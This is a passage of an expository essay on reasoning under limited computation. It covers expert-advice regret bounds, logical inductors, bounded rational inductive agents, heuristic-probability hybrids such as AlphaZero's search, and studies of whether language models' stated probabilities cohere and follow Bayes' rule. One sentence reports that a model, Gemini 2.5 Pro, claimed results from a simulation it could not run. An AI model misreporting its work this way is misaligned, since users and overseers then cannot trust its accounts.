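After two days the learner has an expected regret of 0.73, since A made no mistakes.

The method works because the learner can't lose much without shrinking the total weight. Before the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1, the three weights total 3 at the start, 2.5 after the first day and 2 after the second. They fall by a sixth and then by a fifth, which is half the learner's expected loss each time. But the total can never fall below the weight of the best expert, which shrinks only when that expert makes a mistake. The learner therefore can't keep losing much more than the best expert does. A careful version of this argument shows that after T rounds

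expected regret ≤ (ln n)/η + ηT/8

The first term reflects the learner not knowing at the start which expert is best, and the second reflects the risk of overreacting to each round. Setting η to √(8 ln n / T) makes the two terms equal. Average regret is then at most √(ln n / (2T)), so it is no more than ε after ln(n)/(2ε²) rounds.

With a billion experts and ε = 0.1, this takes about 1,036 rounds, with η = 0.4. With a thousand experts it takes about 345, so a pool a million times larger needs only three times as many rounds. Halving ε quadruples the number of rounds. *Online Prediction in Sub-linear Space* (2022) uses a looser bound, with ηT in place of ηT/8, which would require eight times as many. These figures are for expected loss. Over 1,036 rounds, there is a less than 5% chance that the learner's random choices add more than 0.04 to its average loss. The learner doesn't need to know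 T in advance. *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice* (2020) describes a version that lowers η over time and still achieves regret of the best possible order, √(T ln n).

Multiplicative weights isn't exactly optimal, and the optimal method is hard to find. Calder and Drenska (2026), in *On prediction from expert advice with more than five experts*, report that the game has been solved exactly only for up to five experts. With up to four, the opponent's optimal strategy is to rank the experts by past success and then, at random, advance either those in odd places or those in even places. This strategy was conjectured to be optimal for any number of experts, but it fails with five. Calder and Drenska prove that with six or more, no fixed rule based on rank alone is optimal, so the worst possible opponent must also respond to the gaps between the experts' scores. Their results also show that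 in long games that end at a random time, with a very large pool, the guarantee for exponential weights is only about 13% worse than the best possible.

### What a regret bound leaves out

These guarantees apply to the heuristics described earlier. For example, a learner can treat each of the 186 million versions of take-the-best with nine cues as an expert. After 952 comparisons with feedback, its expected accuracy will be within ten percentage points of the best version's.

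That guarantee is weak for the German cities, where even a random order came within six points of the best one. Ranking the cues by validity came within 1.6 points. Guaranteeing that the learner would do as well would take about 37,000 comparisons, and there are only 3,403 pairs of cities. The learner would probably do much better than its guarantee, since the city populations weren't chosen to make it fail. But the bound alone is no reason to prefer the pool to the simpler method of ranking cues by validity.

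The bound is also stated in rounds of feedback and doesn't account for computation. The learner can learn from surprisingly little data, but it has to run all 186 million versions in every round and store a weight for each. If the experts come from a structured family, a cleverer algorithm may avoid listing them all, but in general a large pool requires a lot of computation.

A learner can also have low regret and still predict poorly. If every expert is wrong 40% of the time, the learner may be too. Regret measures how a method compares with a specified pool, which a limited agent is more likely to be able to determine than whether the method is good.

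### Bayes' rule as a special case

Multiplicative weights with η = 1 becomes Bayes' rule when the experts announce probabilities and incur logarithmic loss, which is −ln p for an expert that gave probability p to what happened. The update multiplies the expert's weight by exp(ln p) = p, which is the likelihood in Bayes' rule, and the weights are credences in the experts. If three equally weighted forecasters give rain probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and it rains, their new normalised weights are 0.53, 0.33 and 0.13.

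The Bayesian mixture also has a regret guarantee. With n experts, it gives any sequence of outcomes at least 1/n of the probability that the best expert gave it, so its total regret never exceeds ln n. For a billion experts that is 20.7, however many rounds there are. The guarantee holds even if none of the experts describes the process that generates the data. By contrast, the usual justification for Bayes' rule, that a Bayesian does at least as well on average as anyone else, depends on the data coming from the prior, an assumption that is often hard to interpret and rarely true.

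Other losses require different updates. Under the 0-to-1 loss in the first example, the weights determine the probability of following each forecaster and aren't credences that the forecaster is right. After two days, A's weight of 0.5 doesn't mean that A has an even chance of being the best forecaster.

Some statisticians use regret bounds to argue against the view that a limited agent should approximate Bayes. They accept the complete class theorem, which shows that, under certain conditions, some Bayesian method does at least as well as any given method in every possible world. But the theorem doesn't identify that Bayesian method or show that it runs quickly. Some methods that no other method beats in every world still do badly in the actual one. A fast method that is slightly worse than the best of these may be more useful than a Bayesian method with a poor prior.

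A regression problem illustrates the computational side of this argument. Someone makes a list u of a million numbers by picking 100 coordinates at random, giving them values drawn from a bell curve, and setting the rest to zero. An agent has to recover u from 10,000 known vectors x, each with a million coordinates, and the number y = u · x for each vector, which is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. The agent knows exactly how u was generated, so it has the correct prior and only has to compute u, but there are about 10^442 ways to choose the 100 coordinates.

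A non-Bayesian method solves this easily if the vectors are sufficiently random. Of all the lists that fit the data, it chooses the one whose coordinates have the smallest sum of absolute values. For example, the equation 2a + b = 4 has infinitely many solutions, including (0, 4), (1, 2) and (2, 0). Their sums are 4, 3 and 2, and the method chooses (2, 0), which contains a zero. Minimising the sum tends to produce zeros, and standard software can do it quickly even with a million coordinates. People have also solved the problem by approximate Bayesian inference, but with considerably more effort.

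The gap has narrowed since statisticians first raised this objection. In 2016, Yun Yang, Martin Wainwright and Michael Jordan proved that, for a noisy version of the problem, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo finds the right coordinates in a number of steps roughly proportional to the total number of coordinates, here a million. The proof requires conditions on the data and a prior that limits how many coordinates can be nonzero. They also showed that a posterior may concentrate on the right answer while the simulation still takes too long to find it. So the example is evidence that approximating Bayes is difficult, more than that it is impossible. It can work well on suitable problems, but getting it to work is a research problem in itself, and a method designed directly for the task may be simpler.

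### Bets on unproved sentences

A pool of experts can also assign credences to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. An ideal Bayesian agent is logically omniscient, so it can't be uncertain about them. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a standard for such credences that a computer program can meet.

"Logical Induction" treats credences as prices in a market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a credence of 0.1 means that anyone can buy or sell a share for 10 cents. Meanwhile, a slow, mechanical process proves theorems and publishes them. By day n, it might have published every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

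The experts are traders. A trader is a program that produces a set of buy and sell orders each day, based on all the prices so far, including today's. A trader is efficient if its running time on day n is at most a polynomial in n. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the theory, notes that a different limit on running time would work too.

Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share every day. Until the proof appears, the trader could lose everything it has spent. If the proof appears on day 10, the most it ever risked is $5, and from then on it gains 50 cents a day without limit. This trader exploits the market, which means that its possible losses stay below some fixed amount while its possible gains have no limit. The possible gains and losses are found by valuing its shares in every way consistent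 with the proofs published so far.

A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it. This relaxes the coherence argument for ideal Bayesian credences, which lets a bookmaker use any combination of bets that guarantees a profit, however hard it is to find. Under that argument, a bookmaker could profit from knowing a single theorem that the agent didn't. Garrabrant and colleagues count only strategies that a program can carry out efficiently and whose profits grow without limit. An agent with limited computation can therefore meet their standard while remaining ignorant of many theorems.

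### What a logical inductor learns

Most of the theorems about logical inductors have similar proofs. If the prices lacked some desirable property, a simple trader could exploit them.

- **Prices settle down.** If the price of a sentence kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy at the low price, sell at the high one, and repeat this forever.
- **In the limit, prices obey the laws of probability.** If two sentences can't both be true, the price of "A or B" must approach the sum of their separate prices. Otherwise a trader could buy whichever side is cheaper and sell the other. Theorems approach a price of 1 and refutable sentences approach 0.
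- **Prices can run ahead of proof.** Suppose a very slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but nobody can prove this in general. Running the program on input n would eventually prove the statement for that input. The statements themselves are easy to write down, so the price of the nth one approaches 1 by day n, even if the program would take a million years to finish. A trader that bought such statements cheaply would profit each time a proof arrived.
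- **Unpredictable sentences get sensible odds.** Consider a sequence of claims that certain digits of π are 7s, where the digits become remote so quickly that no trader can compute them in time. If the price were 5 cents infinitely often, a trader could buy at that price and, with about one claim in ten true, gain 5 cents a share on average. If no efficient strategy can tell which of the claims are more likely to be true, their prices therefore approach 10 cents.

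Garrabrant and colleagues compare the third result to the situation of the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who received many unproved formulas from Srinivasa Ramanujan. After verifying enough of them, Hardy could reasonably trust the next one before proving it.

Logical inductors can also have accurate credences about their own credences. This is difficult because of sentences such as "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents", which is worth $1 if its price is below 50 cents and nothing otherwise. If traders switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would balance their orders. The theory therefore requires each trader's orders to change continuously with the prices. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another must then place no order at some price in between, so there are always prices that balance the orders.

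The same requirement makes it possible to construct a logical inductor. The algorithm lists all efficient traders and adds one more to the pool each day. It runs each trader with every possible whole-dollar budget and reduces any order that could take the trader over budget. It then combines these copies into one large trader, giving the kth trader with a budget of b dollars a weight of 2^(−k−b), and searches for prices at which the combined trader would gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n, however the unsettled sentences turn out. Those daily limits add up to less than $1, so the combined trader never exploits the market. No efficient trader can exploit it either. If one did, the combined trader would too, because it includes a fixed share of that trader's gains and the others' total losses are bounded.

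### Limits of logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use". The algorithm looks for suitable prices by brute force and has to allow for more traders every day. Garrabrant and colleagues compare it to Solomonoff induction, which nobody can run but which has influenced practical methods that combine many models. Unlike Solomonoff's prior, a logical inductor is computable, so a machine could meet the standard in principle.

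The guarantees apply only in the long run, so they don't tell us how confident to be in a particular conjecture this year. A market could assign absurd prices for the first trillion days and still be a logical inductor, because a finite number of bad days can't give a trader unlimited profits. We also can't generally calculate how long to wait for good prices. Suppose a program could compute, for any theorem and any price below $1, a day after which the theorem would always trade above that price. We could then use the program to decide whether any given sentence is provable, which no program can do in general.

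A logical inductor also does no metareasoning about what to think about. It eventually assigns a price to every sentence, whether or not anyone needs it. Garrabrant and colleagues list metareasoning and efficient use of resources as unsolved parts of the problem. Their theory adds an account of how credences can improve through thinking alone. For example, Einstein's calculation could change the price of "general relativity implies the drift in Mercury's orbit", although Garrabrant and colleagues leave open whether this fully explains why old evidence can support a new theory.

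### From prices to actions

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) explain why a logical inductor can't be turned into an agent just by maximising expected utility with its prices as probabilities. An agent never observes what would have happened if it had acted differently, so nothing corrects a mistaken belief about an action it never takes. Randomising over actions would help, but they don't think a rational agent should have to do so. They instead judge advice only by the rewards the agent actually gets when it follows it.

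The experts in this theory are hypotheses. In each round, a hypothesis recommends one of the available actions and promises a reward between 0 and 1. The agent chooses an action and estimates the reward it will receive. It rejects a hypothesis whenever the hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate. A bounded rational inductive agent has to meet two conditions:

1. Its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run.
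2. If it keeps rejecting a hypothesis, it must also keep testing it by taking the recommended action, and the tests must justify the rejections. The total reward from the tests must fall short of the total promised by an amount that grows without limit.

The first condition alone is easy to satisfy, because an agent can always choose badly and expect little reward. The second condition rules this out, because a hypothesis that reliably predicts higher reward would show that the agent's estimates are too low.

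Savage's bet on a digit of π shows how the conditions work together. In round t, the agent can accept a sure payment or bet on the 2^t-th binary digit of π. The bet pays 1 if the digit is 1 and nothing otherwise. Suppose the sure payment alternates between 0.3 and 0.6, and the agent can't predict these digits better than chance. It should then bet when the sure payment is 0.3 and accept the payment when it is 0.6.

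One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises exactly that amount. Following it always yields what it promises, so the agent can reject it only finitely many times. From some point on, the agent's estimate is therefore at least the sure payment, which is 0.3 or 0.6 depending on the round. Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises 0.49. The bet pays 0.5 on average when the agent tests this hypothesis, so the agent can't keep rejecting it either. The same is true of hypotheses that promise 0.499, 0.4999 and so on. In the long run, the agent's estimate must therefore be at least about 0.5 in the rounds with the lower payment and 0.6 in the others.

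The first condition requires the agent's rewards to match these estimates, so they must average at least 0.55. Always taking the sure payment yields 0.45 and always betting yields 0.5. The only way to reach 0.55 is to bet in nearly all the rounds where the payment is 0.3 and in almost none of the others. A hypothesis that promises 0.9 for the bet doesn't change this. The reward falls short of that promise by 0.4 per test on average, or about 40 over 100 tests, so the agent can reject the hypothesis in nearly every round while testing it occasionally.

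Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent by holding an auction in each round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to its current wealth. The highest bidder pays its bid, chooses the agent's action and keeps the reward. Overconfident hypotheses therefore lose wealth and win less often. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance, for example 1/(t × i²) for hypothesis i in round t. Over time, each hypothesis's allowances add up to an unlimited amount, so even one with a poor record gets further chances. But the total allowance paid per round shrinks towards zero, so the average amount by which the agent can overestimate its rewards does too.

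The agent needs only slightly more computation than the hypotheses it tests. If their running time grows within some bound, the agent can run within that bound multiplied by a factor that grows as slowly as we like. It can't generally run within the original bound, so it can't be one of its own hypotheses. The agent runs much faster than logical induction, but it may still take very long to learn.

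### Where low regret is the wrong goal

This theory also covers problems in which the environment predicts the agent. Suppose an agent can take a safe option that gives a reward of 0.5, or a risky one that gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the safe option in this same problem and 0 otherwise. An ideal Bayesian agent that always knew what it would choose would face a contradiction. If it knew it would take the safe option, the risky one would look better, and if it knew it would take the risky one, the safe one would look better.

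A bounded rational inductive agent learns to take the safe option nearly every time. A hypothesis can recommend this option with a promised reward of 0.5 and always be correct, while the risky option yields no reward whenever the agent takes it.

Judged by regret, however, the agent does badly. Each time it takes the safe option, the risky one would have given a reward of 1, so its regret is 0.5 per round. Taking the risky option also produces a regret of 0.5, because the agent gets nothing when it could have had 0.5. No agent that chooses without randomising can achieve low regret here, even though the safe option is plainly better. Oesterheld and colleagues add that minimising regret can even require minimising reward. Regret is a sensible measure for a weather forecaster, whose forecasts don't affect the weather, but it can be misleading for an agent whose rewards depend on predictions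 of its choice.

Other agents are the most common source of such predictions. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Learners that minimise regret end up defecting. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two bounded rational inductive agents can instead learn to cooperate, even though each cares only about its reward in the current round. Cooperation isn't guaranteed, because the same theorem allows many other outcomes, including some close to mutual defection.

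Unlike Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality, the theory doesn't guarantee performance on a particular machine, but it does provide a general method for constructing agents. The designer doesn't have to find the best program in advance, because the agent learns which hypotheses to follow. However, the agent must face similar problems repeatedly and is guaranteed to choose well only eventually, so this doesn't help with a one-off decision, such as a patient's choice between two operations.

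### Probabilities from parts that have none

A trader in a logical inductor can profit from inconsistent prices without estimating whether the sentences it trades are true, or even interpreting what they mean. Suppose each share pays $1 if its sentence is true, and a share of "A or B" costs 30 cents while a share of A costs 40. A trader that buys the first and sells the second gains 10 cents at once. If A is true, the two $1 payouts cancel out. If A is false, the trader owes nothing on the share it sold, and the share it bought still pays $1 if B is true. The trader therefore makes at least 10 cents in every case. Repeated trades like this push the prices towards agreement with the laws of probability.

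This makes traders more like scientific theories than like Bayesian hypotheses. A Bayesian hypothesis must assign a probability to every possible observation, and the credences in a full set of rival hypotheses must add to 1. But the law of conservation of energy doesn't imply any particular half-life for tritium, and a physicist can use it alongside many other theories. A trader can specialise in a few sentences and make no trades in the rest. The algorithm also adds new traders over time, much as scientists keep thinking of new theories, whereas an ideal Bayesian agent has every hypothesis from the start.

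On this reading, a trader's wealth might measure how close its theory is to the truth. The comparison has two weaknesses. First, traders compete for wealth in a way that theories don't compete for truth. Second, if a successful trader split its money equally among 100 slightly different versions of itself, each would have a hundredth of the wealth, but their theories would be about as accurate as the original.

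The second weakness is in the algorithm itself. A trader's initial influence depends on its place in the list, and the proof works for any list that includes every efficient trader. The algorithm also never eliminates a trader for losing money, because copies with larger budgets continue to trade. High wealth may therefore reflect an early place in the list as well as successful trades. Wealth has a clearer role in a bounded rational inductive agent, where a hypothesis that has run out of money can't win the auction. Even there, wealth measures whether a hypothesis has earned the rewards it promised, which may happen through good luck or because it promised very little.

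Neither weakness affects the theorem that a logical inductor's prices come to behave like probabilities. These prices are explicit probabilities, since the algorithm stores them and calculates with them. The traders take the prices as inputs, but they can respond by fixed rules and need no credences of their own. Examining an agent's parts one at a time therefore can't show whether it uses explicit probabilities, because every procedure in the pool may be a heuristic even when the system as a whole assigns a credence of 10% to the claim that a remote digit of π is a 7.

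## Combining probability and heuristics in one agent

An agent that combines explicit probabilities with heuristics can use a heuristic to pick a small set of possibilities and then apply Bayes' rule to those. It can also use probabilities to decide which heuristic to run, or use probabilities for some kinds of problem and heuristics for others. The combination fails when two parts of the agent give conflicting answers to the same question, when both count the same evidence, or when a designer replaces one part with its ideal version and leaves the rest unchanged.

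### A heuristic picks the model

The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued in 1986 that finite beings can't make extensive use of probabilities, because updating them takes too much work. Greco (2025), in *Humility and Complexity*, replies that yes-or-no beliefs have the same problem, and illustrates this with Daniel Dennett's story of three robots that don't use probabilities. The first has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb. It pulls out the wagon that holds the battery but overlooks the bomb, which is on the same wagon. The second works out the consequences of its plan first, and the bomb goes off while it is proving that the wheels will turn more times than there are wheels. The third ignores irrelevant consequences, but its bomb explodes while it is still listing them.

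Any agent therefore has to narrow a problem down before solving it, and Greco sees no reason why it shouldn't then use probabilities to solve it. Suppose a poker player can call a $30 bet to win a pot of $90. The player considers only hands the opponent could have been dealt from a standard pack, and should call if their credence in winning is above 25%. In this small model, the credence that the opponent holds a countess of clovers is zero. Bayes' rule can never raise a credence of zero, so a player who saw that card would have to build a new model.

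The player could instead reserve 1% for "something else". Greco objects that the player cannot say what calling would pay in a situation they have not imagined. The rest of the model would also assign probability 1 to the better hand taking the money, even though an angry loser might pull out a gun. Greco concludes that open-mindedness means being ready to change models, and admits that no one has a good account of how people choose them. Leonard Savage reached a similar position in 1954. He thought it "utterly beyond our power to plan a picnic" by comparing every possible policy, and could state no general criteria for choosing a smaller problem.

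Laskey (2013), in *The Bounded Bayesian*, proves that switching between models can work even if the choice of what to try next is crude. The agent has a finite list of forecasting models but can run only two at a time. In each period it does the following:

1. Forecast the next event with the current model.
2. Draw an alternative from the list, using any heuristic.
3. For each of the two models, multiply its prior by the probability it gave to everything observed so far.
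4. Keep the model with the larger product.

If one model on the list is correct and the heuristic never stops returning to every model, the agent's forecasts converge to those of the correct model and of the full Bayesian mixture, which the agent can't compute. This holds even if the chance of drawing the correct model is tiny or shrinks over time, as long as the agent keeps returning to it. Because the agent holds one model at a time, its opinions can change abruptly. Laskey compares these changes to the paradigm shifts that Thomas Kuhn described in science.

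The third step takes a lot of memory because the agent must score each newly drawn model on all the past data. A manager who consults a panel of forecasters can avoid this by having each forecaster keep a running score. An agent working alone might compare models only over a trial period of fixed length, but Laskey shows that its forecasts then don't converge.

Suppose the correct model gives an alarm a probability of 50% each day, a rival gives it 70%, and their priors are equal. In a ten-day trial, the rival ends up more probable if there are at least seven alarms, which happens 17% of the time. The agent will therefore repeatedly drop the correct model, however long it runs. With 100-day trials, the rival ends up more probable less than 2% of the time, but an agent that starts with a bad model keeps it for longer. Laskey suggests starting with short trials and lengthening them.

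These results concern the long run. How well the agent forecasts this year depends on whether its heuristic proposes good models early, and the theorem puts no limit on how long that may take. If no model on the list is correct, the version with full memory settles on the model with the best average logarithmic score, but that model may still forecast poorly.

### Probability picks the method

An agent can also hold probabilities about the tasks it will face and use them to choose how to tackle them. Estimating the value of a computation is one example. Davis, in *Rational representations of uncertainty*, extends the idea to the choice of representation, meaning the form in which the agent stores what it knows. The value of a representation r is

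Σ P(t) × U(r, t) − (cost of storing r) − (cost of learning r)

where the sum is over tasks t, P(t) is the probability of facing t, and U(r, t) is the utility of solving t with the best algorithm for r, after deducting the cost of running it.

In Davis's example, an observer has to predict a shopper's next step. The observer could store a table that gives the probability of each next step after every possible sequence of steps. Each prediction then takes a single look-up, but the table is huge and useless in any other shop. Alternatively, the observer could model the shopper's goals and work out the likely route. That takes longer but carries over to new shops. Suppose the table is worth 10 in a familiar shop and nothing elsewhere, the model of goals is worth 8 everywhere, and both take the same resources to store and learn. The table is better as long as the chance of an unfamiliar shop is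 below 20%.

The observer could simplify the table further by storing only the most common next step. This heuristic uses no probabilities, but it is good enough for guessing where the shopper will go. A robot that should stop whenever the chance of a collision exceeds 5% needs the probabilities, because a less common step may cause a collision even when the most common one is harmless. So whether an agent should represent uncertainty depends partly on what it has to decide.

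The best algorithm also depends on the representation. Suppose the shopper has k sub-goals, each with ten possible values, and the observer has seen five steps that together had a prior probability of one in 1,000. Exact calculation takes 10^k operations for each candidate next step. Simulation takes about 1,000 runs, each with k + 5 random choices, to produce one that matches the observed steps. With three sub-goals, exact calculation takes 1,000 operations and one matching simulation takes about 8,000. With six, exact calculation takes a million and one matching simulation about 11,000. But if the observer needs 2,000 matching simulations for an accurate estimate, simulation takes about 22 million random choices with six sub-goals, which is more work than exact calculation.

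Davis concedes that the formula is hard to use. An agent rarely knows which tasks it will face, and searching through every possible representation is intractable. The suggested solution is to keep representations that have worked before and adapt them by small changes. The probabilities may not have to be accurate. In the shop example, any estimate on the same side of 20% as the true probability leads to the right choice.

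### Each handles its own domain

The simplest way to combine probability and heuristics is to use them for different problems. A compressor operator can use Bayes' rule for the vibration alarm, because its error rate is known, and follow a fixed checklist for everything else. Problems arise when a result from one method is used in the other.

Suppose an inspection on the checklist ends with the note "seal intact", and the operator enters this into the Bayesian calculation as a certainty. No number of later alarms can then change the conclusion. If the inspection misses one crack in ten and always passes an intact seal, the note should lower the credence in a crack from 1% to about 0.1%. One alarm would then raise it to 1.8%, and a second, independent alarm would raise it to 25%, above the 6% at which the operator should replace the seal. The checklist can still end in a yes or no, but the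 calculation has to treat that answer as evidence with an error rate.

### Tree search as a mixed agent

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, taught itself chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Before each move, it builds a tree of possible continuations. It starts from the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest score until it reaches a position it hasn't evaluated. A neural network then estimates how good that position is and gives each legal move a weight. The program adds the estimate to the running average of every move on the path, goes back to the start and repeats. The score of a move is

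Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the move's average value so far, here on a scale from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win. P is the network's weight for the move, n is the number of times the program has searched the move, N is the number of searches from that position, and c is a constant. With c = 1 and N = 100, two moves might compare as follows.

| Move | Q | P | n | Search bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
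| A | 0.55 | 0.1 | 60 | 0.1 × 10 / 61 = 0.016 | 0.566 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.6 | 40 | 0.6 × 10 / 41 = 0.146 | 0.646 |

The program searches B next, although A has done better so far. (The other moves share the remaining 0.3 of the weight, in amounts too small to matter here.)

Q is the closest of these numbers to a credence. The network learns to predict the results of games the program plays against itself, so in a game without draws its estimates are probabilities of winning. These probabilities are explicit because the program stores and averages them. Chess involves no chance, so the uncertainty they express comes entirely from limited computation. But Q isn't a Bayesian posterior, because it weights each continuation by how often the program searched it, which depends partly on the bonus.

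The network learns P by imitating how earlier searches divided their time, so a weight of 0.6 isn't a 60% credence that the move is best, even though the weights for all legal moves add up to 1 and programmers call them prior probabilities. The program never updates P by Bayes' rule during the search, and P's influence fades as n grows. N and n are counts, and c is a setting that the programmers tune. The total isn't a probability either, since B's bonus alone would be 6 if the program hadn't searched B.

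The bonus can also affect which move the program plays, because in competition AlphaZero plays the move it has searched most. If both averages stayed the same, the program would search B 69 times in a row, giving it 109 searches to A's 60. If time ran out then, it would play B, the move with the lower average. A's count would catch up with B's after about 400 searches in all. The heuristic takes far less work than the value-of-computation estimate it replaces, but in a short search it can influence the choice of move more than the evidence does.

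### How the combination breaks

An agent whose parts keep separate credences can contradict itself. Suppose one part gives a credence of 0.7 to the train being late, and another gives 0.5 to its being on time. An agent that bets on both credences will pay $1.20 for two bets, exactly one of which will return $1, so it is certain to lose 20 cents. The contradiction can also do harm outside betting. The same agent might pay for a taxi because the train will probably be late and also reserve a seat on the train. Storing each credence in one place, where every part can read it, prevents the most direct conflicts.

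An agent can also count the same evidence twice. Suppose a heuristic uses the compressor's alarm to estimate a 15% chance of a cracked seal, which is the correct posterior. If the Bayesian part takes that figure as a prior and updates on the alarm again, it reaches 77%. Each step looks reasonable, and the error is visible only if the agent records what the 15% was based on. The same thing can happen when an agent invents a model to explain surprising data. Laskey's procedure scores a new model on past data, which is legitimate if the model's prior is the one the agent would have given it before seeing those data. A model made to fit those data should usually have a low prior.

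The least obvious hazard is that improving one part of an agent can make the whole agent perform worse. In *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky describes someone who gets through a maze by keeping their left hand on the wall. The rule needs almost no memory and works whenever walls connect the entrance to the exit. At one junction, the maze's owner truthfully tells the walker that the shortest path goes right, but the walker should still go left. Turning right just once may put the walker's hand on a block of walls disconnected from the rest, and following the rule from there means circling the block forever. Turning right is best only for someone who will also follow the rest of the shortest path.

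Economists call the general principle the theory of the second best, which Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster set out in 1956. If one of the conditions for an optimum can't be met, satisfying the others may no longer be desirable. Suppose a factory can sell q tonnes at a price of 100 − q dollars each, and each tonne costs $20 to make and causes $40 of pollution damage that the factory doesn't pay for. A monopolist maximises profit by making 40 tonnes, which is also the best output for society, with a net benefit of $800. If a regulator breaks up the monopoly and competition drives the price down to $20, output rises to 80 tonnes and the extra pollution reduces the net benefit to zero.

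Errors inside an agent can offset each other in the same way. Suppose an agent has two sensors that always agree because they share a wire, and a positive reading is nine times as likely if a fault is present as if it is absent. The agent wrongly treats the sensors as independent, but it is also too cautious and uses a ratio of only 3 for each reading. Starting from even odds, it multiplies 3 by 3 after two positive readings and reaches the correct credence of 90%. If a designer corrects only the ratio, the credence rises to nearly 99% and becomes less accurate. A designer should therefore test a correction in the whole agent, as Russell and Subramanian's definition of bounded optimality would require.

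### Do language models' probabilities fit together?

General-purpose language models aren't designed to keep a single set of credences, so their stated probabilities are a good place to look for contradictions. *From Prompts to Posteriors* includes a test with 30 sets of forecasting questions. Some sets checked whether the probabilities of rival outcomes added up to 1, others whether a narrow claim got a higher probability than a broader one that included it, and the rest whether one event got the same probability under two descriptions. When the researchers asked each question in a separate chat, usually more than half the sets had answers that would let someone betting against the model win money whatever happened. When they asked all the questions in one chat, this fell to 10% of sets for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to a single set for the smaller Gemma 4. The models largely kept their answers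 consistent when they could see them, which suggests that the contradictions came more from the lack of a lasting record than from a failure to understand the rules of probability.

Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested Jev, a model that the company TypeSafe built to return probabilities instead of text. For each of three possible labels on 160 passages, they asked separately whether the label applied and whether it didn't. The two probabilities should add up to 1, and Jev's sums were off by 0.064 on average. The average error for Qwen3.8-27B, a general-purpose model with its reasoning switched off, was 0.122 when it stated a probability in words and 0.293 when the researchers took the probability from its first word, "yes" or "no". With the first-word method, Qwen rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs.

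Jev still wasn't coherent. Its probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average, so an agent that bought a bet paying $1 on each label at Jev's prices would lose 14 cents on average. Random variation between repeated calls accounts for only about a fifth of Jev's negation error.

A harder test requires the model to reason through something it can't observe. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven recent models short sets of records, such as conflicting news reports about whether a factory will close, along with each source's past accuracy. In one example, the correct probability that a certain newspaper is careful is 0.258. The factory closes with probability 0.114 if it is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall probability must be

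0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Potash asked for each of these numbers in a separate chat and compared the model's direct answer with the one its other answers implied. The gaps below are in log-odds, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points for a claim near 50%.

| Model | Average gap | Gap that persists across wordings | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 400 |
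| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 1,100 |

The persistent gap comes from a subset of questions that Potash asked in three wordings. It gives extra weight to large errors, so it can exceed the average gap. For Claude Opus 5.5, Grok and GLM, the persistent gap is indistinguishable from zero in these data.

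The two best models were off by less than two percentage points on average. Gemini and GLM had the same average gap, but much of GLM's seems to come from answers that shift with the wording, so asking several times and averaging should help. Gemini's errors mostly stay the same across wordings, so averaging won't remove them. All seven models were nearly perfect on synthetic problems that stated every number. The largest gaps came from questions that described the evidence in words and combined several linked claims. Longer reasoning on the same question didn't make a model more coherent.

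A large gap is a useful warning of error even when nobody knows the right answer. Depending on the model, answers with a gap above 0.5 had two to five times the error of those with a gap below 0.1. But the gap doesn't show which number to trust. The indirect calculation was closer to the truth in only 39–49% of cases, so an agent can't correct its credences by always preferring one method.

### Do they follow Bayes' rule?

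An agent can have coherent credences at every moment and still update them wrongly on new evidence. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, tested language models on sequences of flips from biased coins. The models broadly updated as Bayes' rule requires, and their errors came mainly from poor starting assumptions about the coin.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* used a more demanding task. In each of five invented worlds, a model had to identify which of eight classes a protein belonged to by choosing and interpreting up to six experiments. The prompt gave all the relevant probabilities, so there was a single correct posterior after every result. Models that had to answer without reasoning ended with at least 30 percentage points less credence in the right class than an ideal Bayesian that chose its own experiments. When the same models could reason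 first, their posteriors were nearly exact, and Gemma 4 matched the ideal Bayesian throughout.

In the harder version, Gemini 2.5 Pro had reported results from a simulation it couldn't run. With access to Python, it wrote a working Monte Carlo program and matched the ideal Bayesian. This fits the arrangement Greco describes, in which a language model sets up a small probabilistic problem by means nobody fully understands and ordinary code solves it. But the prompt supplied the classes, the experiments and the prior, so the model didn't have to do the hard part of the setup.

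The researchers also played Twenty Questions with the models, using an open-ended list of candidate animals. They had no external posterior for comparison, so they checked whether each model's beliefs followed from its own judgements of how likely each answer was. With reasoning switched on, Gemma 4 stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. Earlier systems used a fixed program instead of the language model to update beliefs. The researchers found that current reasoning models do about as well without one, but they still recommend keeping a written record of the agent's credences so that they stay consistent across separate conversations.

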